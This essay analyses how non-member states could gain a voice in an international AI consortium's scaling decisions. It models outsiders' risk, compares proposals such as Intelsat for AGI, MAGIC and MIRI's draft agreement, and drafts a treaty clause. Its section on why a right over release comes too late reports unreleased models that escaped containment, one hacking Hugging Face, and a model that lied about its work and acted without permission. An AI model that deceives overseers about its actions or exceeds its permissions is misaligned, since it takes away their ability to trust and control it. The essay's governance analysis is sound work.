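# Giving Non-Member States a Voice in an International AI Consortium's Scaling Decisions

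## What it would mean for outsiders' risk to count

An international AI consortium is a joint project in which several governments own and oversee the development of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The plans researchers have published since 2023 differ on who would belong. Unless every state joined, there would be outsiders, meaning non-member states and their populations. They would live with the consequences if one of the consortium's models went badly wrong, but they would have no part in the decision to build it unless the members gave them one.

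The arguments for pooling the work are mostly about safety and the balance of power. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found three recurring reasons: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so several countries must help check compliance; harm from AI can cross borders; and states that race one another may neglect safety. Some of the plans go beyond regulation and reserve the most powerful models for a single shared laboratory.

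One detailed plan of this kind is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Intelsat was the satellite organisation, founded in 1964, in which states voted mainly in proportion to their use of the system. MacAskill would start with nine founders led by the United States. He thinks a coalition would make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely than a purely American project would, would race less than private companies do, and would be more feasible than a UN-run project, though less legitimate. He holds all this tentatively. His project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, on the theory that a big lead would give members time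 to slow down later. Outsiders could benefit from that slowdown, but they would share the risk of the larger runs and would have to trust the members to slow down.

Governments have taken small steps in this direction. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, European countries have agreed to set up a joint frontier laboratory, due to open in the second quarter of 2027, with a little over 1 billion euros. MacAskill expects the largest single training run to cost about a thousand times that amount by the end of the decade. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

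### The decision that matters, and who is outside it

A scaling decision is a decision to train, or continue training, a more capable model. It is separate from the decision to release the model. The difference matters because a model can do damage before release if someone steals a copy, or if its developers lose control of it while testing it or using it in their own work. A right to object to release comes too late to prevent such damage.

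The training runs at issue are those past a dangerous threshold, a level of capability or computing power beyond which the consortium's own rules treat catastrophe as a serious possibility. Few people would want outsiders consulted about every run. Most proposals express their thresholds in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, because computing power is easy to measure and tends to rise with capability. The numbers vary widely. Scholefield and colleagues list a plan by Tolga Bilge that would move training into a joint laboratory above 10^23 FLOP and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10^25, and a plan by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for a joint laboratory above 10^24. MacAskill's draft treaty sets a threshold at 10^27. Bilge's plan would therefore forbid a run of 10^26 FLOP, while MacAskill's would let any country carry one out without asking. Thresholds also become outdated,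 since better algorithms get the same capability from less computation, and some researchers want revisions every couple of months. Whoever revises the threshold also decides when any right attached to it begins to apply.

About 7.4 billion people would be outside a consortium of MacAskill's nine founders. The founders, with their populations in millions, are the United States (345.4), the United Kingdom (69.1), Canada (40.0), Australia (26.7), New Zealand (5.2), the Netherlands (18.2), Japan (123.8), South Korea (51.7) and Germany (84.6). These are United Nations estimates for the middle of 2024, given in *The Population of the World (2024)* (Pison and Poniakina, 2024). Together the founders have 764.7 million of the world's 8,162 million people, or 9.4%. India alone has nearly twice their combined population.

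MacAskill would invite others to buy in later, and names China, the European Union and Taiwan. If all of them joined, the members' share of the world's population would rise to only about 31%. He concedes that such a small founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

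### Outsider weight: a worked example

Outsider weight, written w, is how much a loss to outsiders counts in a decision compared with an equal loss to members. At w = 0 outsiders' losses do not count, and at w = 1 they count as much as members' losses. The weight w also applies to outsiders' gains.

Suppose a training run would bring members 2 trillion dollars and outsiders 0.5 trillion. An accident would cost members 10 trillion and outsiders 40 trillion. (These figures are invented, and putting everything in dollars leaves out a good deal, deaths above all.) If p is the probability of an accident, the group goes ahead when the weighted gains exceed the weighted expected losses:

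$$2 + 0.5w > p\,(10 + 40w)$$

So it goes ahead as long as p is below

$$p^* = \frac{2 + 0.5w}{10 + 40w}$$

| Outsider weight (w) | Highest accident probability the group accepts | Outsiders' expected loss at that probability (trillion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 14.6% | 5.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 5% | 2.0 |

A selfish group and an impartial one would both go ahead with a training run if the chance of an accident were below 5%, and both would stop if it were above 20%. Between those thresholds, only the selfish group would go ahead. At 10%, for example, members expect to gain 1 trillion and outsiders expect a net loss of 3.5 trillion, so the expected loss for the world as a whole is 2.5 trillion. As protection against this risk, a right for outsiders is worth having to the extent that it changes decisions in this range.

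The table also shows that a small weight on outsiders' risk produces most of the reduction in acceptable risk. Raising w from 0 to 0.25 lowers the acceptable risk by more than 9 percentage points, out of a possible 15, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by only 2.5. An arrangement could therefore fall well short of equal treatment and still prevent most of the runs that a selfish group would wrongly approve.

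Outsiders would still object to some runs even if the consortium gave them equal weight. Considering only their own gains and losses, they would refuse any run with an accident probability above 0.5/40, or 1.25%. Between 1.25% and 5%, a run is good for the world in expectation but bad for outsiders, so a group that weighed everyone equally would impose it on them unless it paid them something.

Changing how the invented example treats the gains makes little difference. If an accident also wiped out the benefits of the run, the band would be 4.8% to 16.7%. The split of the losses matters more, and the example's split is fairly favorable to the members. Outsiders lose four times as much in total, but there are almost ten times as many of them, so each outsider loses about 5,400 dollars and each member about 13,000. If everyone lost the same amount, an impartial group would stop at about 2.3%.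 The gap can narrow when an accident would kill members and outsiders alike, because the members' own losses are then enough to make them cautious. With all the losses a hundred times larger, the band would be only 0.05% to 0.2%.

### How a voice could raise the weight

Members don't have to start caring about outsiders for w to rise, because only the group's behavior matters. A wholly selfish group will act as though w were 0.5 if ignoring outsiders harms its own interests enough. Outsiders with a voice can bring this about by blocking a run, making it less attractive to go ahead, supplying information, or shaming members.

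Letting outsiders block runs is the most direct way to make their risk count. If they could stop any run and thought only of themselves, the limit on accident probability would fall from 20% to 1.25%, which is below the impartial limit of 5%. Bargaining could partly correct this. At an accident probability of 3%, members expect to gain 1.7 trillion and outsiders expect to lose 0.7 trillion, so members could pay outsiders to agree and both would gain. At 10%, members expect to gain only 1 trillion, which cannot cover the outsiders' expected loss of 3.5 trillion. A block held by all the outsiders together, with side payments allowed, would therefore come close to reproducing w = 1. Real blocking rights would probably match it less closely, since members may need to win over only some of the holders.

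Outsiders can lower the members' risk limit without any formal right, by making it more expensive to go ahead. If going ahead costs members an extra c trillion dollars in lost trade or cooperation, their limit becomes (2 − c)/10, so lowering it to 5% takes a penalty of 1.5 trillion. Forethought lists threats that other states could use to bring the United States into a shared project, including withholding chipmaking equipment, closing markets to AI products and, at the extreme, striking data centres. Outsiders able to make any of these threats could use them against a consortium too. Liability is a gentler way to add to members' costs. If members had to compensate outsiders in full after an accident, their limit would be 2/50, or 4%. But the compensation would be hard to collect, because it would come to 40 trillion dollars, and the nine founders' combined national income is about 53 trillion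 a year (at purchasing-power parity, from the figures in Pison and Poniakina). The worst accidents might also leave no one alive to pay or receive it.

Evidence about risk gives outsiders only limited protection. Suppose members put the chance of an accident at 4%, and outsiders' scientists persuade them that it is 12%. A group with w = 0 carries on, since 12% is still below its limit of 20%, but a group with w = 0.25 stops. Evidence changes p, the estimated chance of an accident, but not w, the weight given to outsiders. It therefore protects outsiders only when it shows members that they are in too much danger, or when some other pressure has already given outsiders some weight. The value of p is open to argument. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has said present tests cannot certify a system as safe.

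Shaming makes outsiders' losses politically damaging for members. If members considered only their national accounts, moving the limit from 20% to 10.6% would take a penalty of about 0.94 trillion dollars, nearly half of what they stand to gain. But ministers do not decide by national accounts alone, and a much smaller penalty might be enough if it fell on the right people shortly before an election. The September 2026 call for oversight is an example of public pressure by states, although the Dutch government, which published it, would be a founder under MacAskill's plan rather than an outsider.

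### Do the people at risk have a claim to a say?

There is also an argument from democratic theory that outsiders have a right to take part, whether or not this improves the decision. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates it with a similar case from a Neal Stephenson novel. A billionaire in Texas starts cooling the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere, which helps some countries and hurts others. The countries it hurts have no lawful way to object, and one of them sends soldiers.

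Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, gives the best-known defence of a sweeping version of the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. He argues that a democracy cannot decide who its voters are by a vote, because someone would first have to decide who votes on that. Democracies usually define their voters by shared territory or nationality, but in his view this makes sense only because neighbours' interests tend to be entangled, so the interests themselves should be the criterion. Giving the vote only to those a decision actually affects would be circular, since who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Goodin therefore extends the vote to everyone whom any possible outcome would affect.

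This is the natural reading for a training run. If the run goes well, outsiders may hardly notice it, and a strict "actually affected" test would give them a say only after an accident had happened. But *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the "actually affected" version against Goodin's charge of incoherence.

The main objection to Goodin's version is that it extends the vote too far. He accepts that in principle it would "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". As Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could always have gone to something else, so anyone might have a stake in any choice. People took up the principle to decide where one electorate should end and the next begin, but on Goodin's reading no boundary is justified. Goodin replies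 that practice should approximate the ideal, but Lagerspetz answers that nobody can measure which workable arrangement comes closest. Lagerspetz also worries that voters with nothing at stake may vote from prejudice and outnumber those with a great deal to lose.

This objection is strong against using the principle to draw up electorates in general, but much weaker against a right confined to training runs beyond the dangerous threshold. Such runs would be few, the possible harm would be grave and worldwide, and the members would already have acknowledged this in their own rules. Keeping the right narrow also answers the worry about swamping, because 7.4 billion outsiders would get no say over the consortium's staff or budget. Goodin has since moved some way towards this position. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray 2024), he allows that distant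 people might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems divide up their business.

A narrower rival principle gives a say only to those bound by the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* illustrates the difference with countries outside the World Trade Organization, which are not bound by its rules but are affected by the tariffs it regulates. Most outsiders to an AI consortium would be in the same position. An exception is what MacAskill's plan calls a "country in good standing", a non-member that refrains from frontier training and from attacks on members, and receives benefits in return. Such a country has accepted one of the consortium's most important rules, so it has a fair claim to a say under the narrower principle too.

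None of this settles how much say outsiders should have. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* that a person's vote should be weighted in proportion to how much the decision affects them. In the worked example, outsiders bear 80% of the losses from an accident, which would suggest giving them about 80% of the votes. This differs from setting w = 1, because if outsiders with that share voted purely in their own interest, they would reject every run above 1.25%, including many that an impartial judge would approve.

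Outsiders could also have a say without a vote. For Fung and Gray, influence includes speaking in a council and a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes bypassing governments and having a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity slow the technology down. Where votes for everyone are out of reach, Goodin falls back on compensation under international law, which faces the problem of the 40-trillion-dollar bill.

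### Five questions for any design

A right can satisfy the all-affected principle on paper and still leave the members' limit at 20%. To change a decision it has to work at every step between the treaty and the training run. If there were five such steps and each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all of them would hold only about a third of the time. These are the five questions to put to any design:

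1. Does the right reach the scaling decision? Outsiders may get a say over release, or a share of the profits, while members remain free to train whatever they like.
2. Do its holders know in time? They need to hear of a planned run, and of the evidence about its risks, before the money is spent and the model exists.
3. Can they stop or delay it? If they can only speak, everything depends on whether members have some other reason to listen.
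4. Will they use it against the risk? Outsiders stand to gain from the run as well, and governments can sell their consent. At a 10% accident probability, a state with a thousandth of the outsiders' stake expects to lose about 3.5 billion dollars on balance, so an aid package worth more than that could buy its vote.
5. Will members comply? They would have the hardware on their own soil and 2 trillion dollars waiting, and an outsider's objection would have to hold them back anyway.

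## Finding where the scaling decision is made

Anyone with the text of a charter can answer the first of the five questions, whether a right reaches the scaling decision. The simplest method is to trace an imagined dangerous training run through the text. The first steps are proposing the run, paying for it, checking it against the safety rules, and ordering it to start. The later steps are deciding whether to continue if early tests look bad, whether staff may use the finished model in their own work, and whether to release it. At each step, the reader needs to find out who decides, by what majority, and whether outsiders have any part in it.

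A charter may have no clause about starting a training run. The decision may instead be covered by the list of decisions that need a special majority, the rule for decisions not on that list, the budget, or the definition of a threshold. The rule for unlisted decisions is easy to skip, but it covers the scaling decision in Intelsat for AGI.

### The decision list in Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's draft treaty lists nine "major decisions" that need two-thirds of the votes. Everything else needs a simple majority. Members vote in proportion to their equity, and the United States would hold 52%, so it could pass any unlisted decision alone.

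| Decision that needs two-thirds | Could objectors use it to stop a training run? |
|---|---|
| Which company develops the models | Only when the contract is up for a vote |
| Limits on the model specification, which sets out how the AI should behave | Perhaps for a while, if members settle the specification before training |
| When to deploy a model | No, the model already exists |
| When to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | No, the model already exists |
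| Whether to pass intellectual property to private companies | No |
| Whether to turn away a would-be member | No |
| Whether a non-member is in good standing | No |
| Amendments to the treaty | They could add a rule on training, if the United States agreed |
| Enforcement of the organisation's agreements | Only after a breach, and if the United States agreed |

Starting a training run, continuing one, and deciding its size are not on the list. Forethought introduces the list with the word "include", so someone could argue that an exceptionally dangerous run is also a major decision. But the draft has no procedure for settling that argument, and the more natural reading is that a simple majority decides. On that reading, the United States could start the run by itself, and outsiders could not prevent it with whatever votes they got from the shares that the plan reserves for countries in good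 standing.

The same goes for a pause. MacAskill thinks that pausing for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, yet the other eight founders could not vote for a pause against the wishes of the United States. (They would have kill switches for the data centres, which is a different kind of power.)

The list is deliberately short. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a fairly small number of decisions while the United States runs things day to day, which makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic. That is a reasonable argument for keeping other governments out of ordinary management, but there would be few runs past the dangerous threshold, so it only weakly supports treating those runs as ordinary management.

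The draft does have one rule that affects training, which is that development must follow a responsible scaling policy that members adopt by a supermajority. Such a policy is a written commitment to have certain safeguards in place before training or deploying models with certain dangerous capabilities. This rule probably offers the best chance in the draft to make risks to outsiders count, because a group with just over a third of the votes could block any policy until it won concessions, such as a separate vote on every run past the threshold.

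But the group may get that chance only once. After that, somebody has to judge whether the safeguards for each run are good enough, which is not on the list of major decisions. Precise tests in the policy would leave little to judge, but if it calls only for "adequate" safeguards, the simple majority will decide what is adequate. The draft also has no explicit rule for relaxing the policy later. Enforcement is itself a major decision, so the United States could start a run that breaches the policy and then block the two-thirds vote needed to enforce it.

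The threshold of 10^27 FLOP does not limit the project's own runs. The organisation can also change the threshold by a simple majority, since this is another unlisted decision.

Two further details show why it is better to read the treaty text than the summary of a plan. In the body of his note, MacAskill says that major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty omits that condition. The treaty is also only an interim arrangement. Members would make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A promise to settle outsiders' rights in the definitive arrangements might therefore be fulfilled only after the runs that worried them.

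Funding may be the earliest sign of a training run. Countries and companies that join later would buy equity in stages, so that the sales could help finance successive runs. A new sale would indicate that a bigger run was coming, and a charter could require a vote on the run before the sale went ahead. However, the current draft does not class the budget as a major decision either.

### A promise to stop, and a council of two

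In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) put much more weight on acting early. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a computing threshold, for which they suggest 10^24 FLOP. They think auditing a system after it is built is too late, because it might improve rapidly during training. They want ways to abort a run at signs of dangerous capabilities. The consortium would start with models about as capable as the best of the time (GPT-4) and try to make them provably safe. If that worked, it would slowly make them more capable; otherwise it would stop building and wait for new evidence.

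This rule for stopping is stricter than anything in Intelsat for AGI, but the plan gives nobody the job of applying it, and it has no board, voting rule or standard of proof. The plan also calls for the threshold to come down as algorithms improve, without making anyone responsible for lowering it. The paper is short and leaves political feasibility and detailed rules aside, so it would be unfair to call this a mistake. But a government that joined because of the promise to stop would have no way of knowing who would be responsible for keeping it.

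MAGIC would let every country join, which could leave few outsiders. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that developing countries are likely to suffer some of the greatest damage from dangerous AI, but joining might not give those countries much say. For security, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research, with careful vetting before results reach other researchers, including those from signatory countries, so a signatory could know as little about a planned run as an outsider.

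The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, has drafted far more detailed rules for training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a ban rather than a consortium. Countries would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP until the world knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. A shared, globally monitored project appears only as one possible condition for lifting the ban. A consortium could still reuse much of the text.

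The useful part of the full 2025 treaty text is its rules for smaller runs. A government must report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, and hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China must be at the site, and both must approve in writing. A technical body can then ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds something worrying. Unlike the other two plans, the draft specifies who can block a run at the start and who can pause it partway through.

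An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, sits above the inspectors. It acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The effect of a unanimity rule on safety depends on what happens when members disagree. Here, the ban on larger runs stays in place. If a consortium could train unless its council objected, the same rule would let a single government keep a dangerous run going.

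Unanimity also makes it harder to tighten the limits. The head of the technical body can change the thresholds at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either country could end it. Delay matters because, by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a limit of 10^24 FLOP would let through models that would take 2.7 × 10^25 to train today. (Their draft restricts research partly to prevent this.)

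Every country except the United States and China would be an outsider to these decisions, even if it had signed the agreement. The council may invite signatories of its choice to its debates and give them sensitive information, but they have no vote. Amendments also need only the council's consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council reflects where power lies and keeps the agreement flexible, and they expect that it might grow to include states with significant power or leverage over AI. By that criterion the Netherlands, home of the firm that makes the key chipmaking machines, would get a seat long before Bangladesh, but the states with leverage are often not the ones most exposed to an accident.

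### Why a right over release comes too late

Before release, a model goes through training and then internal use, in which only the consortium's staff, contractors or member governments can use it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Her account rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but neither company disputes it in the replies she prints.

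People at both companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models have indeed caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Unreleased models are also very useful to the people who have them. For example, a mathematician at Anthropic used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A consortium that could not release a model might therefore still get much of what it wanted by using the model internally.

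OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example of how little a decision against release can change. OpenAI planned to launch the model in October 2026 but cancelled in September. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It would also go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

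As a release decision, this went well. OpenAI ran its tests, found a problem and gave up a product. But it had already trained the model, and it then turned to improving the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable. Outsiders with a veto over release would have had nothing left to block and no say over what OpenAI trained next.

Suppose the run in the worked example has a 5% chance of an accident, with 4 percentage points of that risk coming before release and 1 after. Outsiders asked before training would refuse, because they would expect to gain $0.5 trillion and lose $2 trillion. If they were asked only at release, the first 4 points of risk would already have passed. Blocking the release would then save them an expected $0.4 trillion but lose them the $0.5 trillion gain, so they would allow it even if they had an absolute veto and considered only their own interests.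 The split of the risk is invented, but the problem will arise whenever most of the risk comes early and most of the outsiders' benefit comes late.

Control also gets harder once the model exists. Scher and colleagues point out that if a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would take more invasive measures. Stopping before training is at least feasible. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work.

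A charter's wording can help a little here. In Intelsat for AGI, deciding "when to deploy a model" requires two-thirds of the votes, and deployment arguably includes internal use. But the draft doesn't define "deploy", and members eager to use a new model would have reason to read the word narrowly.

### A one-month pause to bring in other states

Another of MacAskill's proposals does apply to training. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for a month when AI crosses a set threshold. It would also convene other countries at that point to draft treaties. The threshold is meant to mark the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including in AI itself.

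Under MacAskill's plan, other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights. Most of these countries train no frontier models, so pausing should be easy for them. The delegates could offer input, but the United States would probably still make the final decisions. MacAskill set aside the idea of giving other countries more power, mainly because he thinks it much less feasible. He compares his plan to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter he says Americans drafted almost entirely.

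The timing of the pause might give delegates' input some weight. MacAskill wants it to come before one country is far ahead of the rest, while others can still make credible threats, such as refusing to supply essential equipment. This would give more influence to outside countries that have something to withhold, but it would do little for a country with no chip industry and almost no army.

A panel of leading experts would declare the crossing, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. The proposal leaves open who would appoint the panel, what would happen if the United States rejected its finding, and what the panel could inspect. If companies' internal models are as far ahead as Mills reports, a panel that saw only public models would declare the crossing late. It would need the right to test unreleased models, and probably to see plans for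 the next training run.

Its members would also have to make a hard judgement. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before there is a serious risk of an AI takeover, but late enough for it to be clear that an explosion may be very near. Those conditions could conflict, since the clearest evidence may be a model that is already dangerous. Because the pause happens only once, the experts might delay it for fear of wasting it. An explosion might also never come, and governments waiting for one could neglect dangers that build up gradually.

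A month is very short for the agenda MacAskill has in mind. His examples include limits on AI development, spending on safety, who may have superintelligent systems, new weapons, the protection of democracy, people's incomes once machines can do their work, the rights of digital minds, and newly valuable resources on Earth and in space. A month would leave only a few days for each. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START arms treaty in 1991.

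MacAskill replies that governments could do most of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with national constitutions, and could extend the pause if they needed more time. The first reply seems right to me only if outsiders help with the drafting, because delegates who arrive to find nine finished texts will not change them much in a month.

The second depends on how far ahead the United States is. Scher and colleagues guess that it could pause alone for around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That would allow a longer pause than MacAskill asks for, though he concedes that every extra month also gives rivals more time to steal model weights.

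Forethought itself says it is unclear whether the enforcement and technical details would work. A consortium could use a narrower version, pausing before every run past the dangerous threshold to decide only whether to go ahead. A month might well be enough for that decision if outsiders had the evidence at the start. This version would also avoid the main weakness of a one-off convention, which is that development resumes afterwards unless the delegates have agreed on something.

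### A clause that reaches training

The wording below attaches outsiders' rights to the scaling decision. It leaves open whether those rights are a vote, a veto or only a hearing, and who sits on the "Outsiders' Body" that holds them. Square brackets mark what negotiators would have to fill in.

1. This article applies to any decision by the Consortium, a member or a contractor to:
   - (a) start a training run that is likely to pass the dangerous threshold, or continue a run that has passed it or has produced unexpected dangerous capabilities;
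   - (b) use a model from such a run for any purpose other than safety testing under the containment rules in Annex [A];
   - (c) release such a model or its weights to anyone outside the Consortium;
   - (d) raise or suspend the dangerous threshold, stop it from falling under paragraph 5, change how the Consortium measures it, exempt a run from it, or weaken the scaling policy.
2. "Training" includes further training of an existing model. Computation from earlier and linked runs counts towards the total.
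3. The Consortium shall notify the Outsiders' Body at least [90] days before the decision takes effect, and shall supply the planned computation, the expected capabilities and all relevant safety results. The period does not begin until the notice is complete.
4. The decision has no effect until the Outsiders' Body has used or waived its rights under Article [B], or the time for using them has run out.
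5. Any threshold in FLOP falls each year to one-third of its previous level. The [Director-General] may lower it further at any time.
6. If the Outsiders' Body and the Consortium disagree about whether this article applies, it applies until [an independent panel] decides otherwise.

Paragraph 2 is meant to stop developers from splitting one large run into several small ones, or from staying under the limit by building on an old model. The MIRI draft deals with old models through a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training. Paragraph 5 lowers the threshold over time, in line with the estimate of threefold yearly progress. This reverses the usual burden, because members who want to keep the threshold where it is have to go through the non-member states, while anyone who wants it lower can wait. If progress were slower than estimated, the clause would gradually catch harmless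 runs, and members would have a fair case for an adjustment.

The 90-day notice period is a guess. It would use up half of a six-month lead if the consortium stood idle, but the consortium would lose little time if it gave notice while still preparing the data and hardware.

Paragraph 1(b) is the easiest to abuse. Developers can describe almost any internal use as testing, and a model that is hard to contain is dangerous during real tests too. The annex would therefore need concrete limits, such as no open internet connection and no work on the code or data for the next model. Outsiders would also need a way to check whether staff followed these limits, which is much harder than noticing a release.

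## What Intelsat gave to smaller users and to non-members

MacAskill modelled his plan on Intelsat because it is a rare case of governments building a costly and strategically important technology together. Its history also shows how much say the weaker countries got. In the early 1960s the United States had the best communications satellites and the rockets to launch them. Its allies had some money and bargaining power, and most other countries could only use what others built.

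According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States committed to a worldwide satellite system in 1961, largely to win support in poorer countries during the Cold War. Congress created a private company, Comsat, to hold the American share. Governments signed an interim agreement in 1964 and launched the first satellite in 1965, and the system reached every continent by 1969. A permanent treaty took effect in 1973, and the members privatised the organisation in 2001. Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, counts 14 member countries in 1964, 68 in 1969 and 109 by the mid-1980s.

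### The interim rules of 1964

At first a committee ran the system, and each member had votes equal to its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the original quotas. The United States had 61.0 percent, the United Kingdom 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Japan 2.0 and Vatican City 0.05.

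Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, but two digits appear to be swapped, because the nineteen quotas add up to 100 only if the figure is 61.0. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes between them, which would shrink everyone else's quota in proportion. An American share of 61.0% could therefore fall no lower than 50.6% (61 × 0.83), still a majority, whereas a share of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%.

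With that majority, the United States could take ordinary decisions alone. On fourteen listed matters, it also needed at least 12.5 votes from other members. These matters included the type of satellite, the main budget categories, large contracts and launches. The list therefore covered the decision to build, which MacAskill's list of major decisions does not. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so they could not act without the United States.

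If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the extra votes needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5 for certain matters. These were the choice of satellites for basic global coverage, and particular budget items, contracts and launches for the early system. At first, objectors needed more than 26.5 of the 39 non-American votes to block one of these decisions, and the fifteen European members had 30.5. After 60 days, objectors needed more than 30.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly the 8.5 votes that the United States then required. The Europeans could therefore only delay a decision by themselves, but they could still block it if any one of those three joined them.

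Smaller countries had much less influence. Ten of the nineteen original members had quotas below 1.5%, so they had no seat on the committee unless they joined with others to reach that figure. If newcomers had reached their 17% limit, they could have helped the United States carry any listed decision against all the other founders. But they could not have blocked one, even by voting together, because the other founders could still have given the United States 32.4 votes. In practice members took most decisions unanimously, so these rules mattered mainly for their effect on bargaining.

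Lowering the required majority after 60 days of disagreement makes sense when the main result of delay is a late satellite. It is a poor rule for a dangerous training run, because 60 days of disagreement don't make the run any safer. A consortium that wanted a similar time limit could lower the required majority only after an agreed set of safety tests had found no problems, and restart the waiting period if new evidence of danger appeared.

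In return for accepting American control, the other members got a promise of new negotiations. The interim agreement called for permanent arrangements by January 1970 that would give every member a chance to contribute to general policy. The interim rules stayed in force until the new treaty took effect in February 1973, more than three years late, by which time the system had reached every continent. Forethought reports that American negotiators wanted to prolong the interim period because they cared most about the early choice of technology. Outsiders who accept a similar promise from an AI consortium should expect the same incentive to delay.

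### Votes under the permanent treaty

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) set up three decision-making bodies. Member states sat in an Assembly of Parties. The signatories, the governments or telecommunications companies that held the shares, sat in a Meeting of Signatories. Both bodies gave each member one vote and required a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. A Board of Governors ran the business, and its members voted in proportion to their use of the system.

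The Board had about twenty governors for the larger investors, who could qualify alone or in groups. Five or more small signatories from the same region could also share a governor, however little they had invested. Each region could have at most two such governors, and the Board at most five.

No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors split any excess equally. If one governor's use justified 52% and there were 24 others, each of the others would gain half a percentage point. That would triple the vote of a regional group that started with 0.25%.

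If the Board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed approval from either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. A governor with 40% of the votes could block the first route, since any share above one-third was enough. But 22 governors on a board of 25 could overrule the largest one by the second route, so that governor needed three allies, however small their shares, to be certain of stopping a decision.

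The regional governors mattered most here, because each counted as one whole governor. Their votes counted for very little on the two-thirds route. Five groups of five signatories, all at the minimum share of 0.05%, would have had 1.25% of the votes before any redistribution, so the large investors could approve a new satellite even if all five groups objected.

Voting by use also reduced the American share of votes as other countries used the system more. By the mid-1980s Comsat had 24% of the Board's votes, according to *The New Cable-TV Act*. This was still the largest share, but too small to block a two-thirds decision alone.

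### What small members could decide

Each member state had one vote in Intelsat's Assembly, and only members voted. The Assembly is therefore a precedent for how a consortium might treat its own weaker members, and only indirectly for how it might treat countries that never joined.

The Assembly had real power over some matters. It could:

- approve amendments to the treaty, subject to ratification;
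- authorise the use of Intelsat's satellites, or the supply of separate ones, for specialised services such as weather observation and navigation;
- require measures to keep Intelsat's activities from conflicting with a treaty that at least two-thirds of its members had joined;
- confirm or reject the Board's choice of director general, and settle the management structure;
- expel a state that had broken its obligations;
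- decide on formal relations with other states and organisations.

It could only comment or make recommendations on:

- general policy and long-term objectives;
- the Board's reports and future programme;
- members' plans for satellite systems of their own.

The Board decided which satellites to build, approved the budgets and placed the contracts. The treaty barred the Assembly from interfering, but the Board had to consider the Assembly's resolutions and report what it had done about them and why. The Assembly normally met only every two years, though a third of the members could call an extra meeting.

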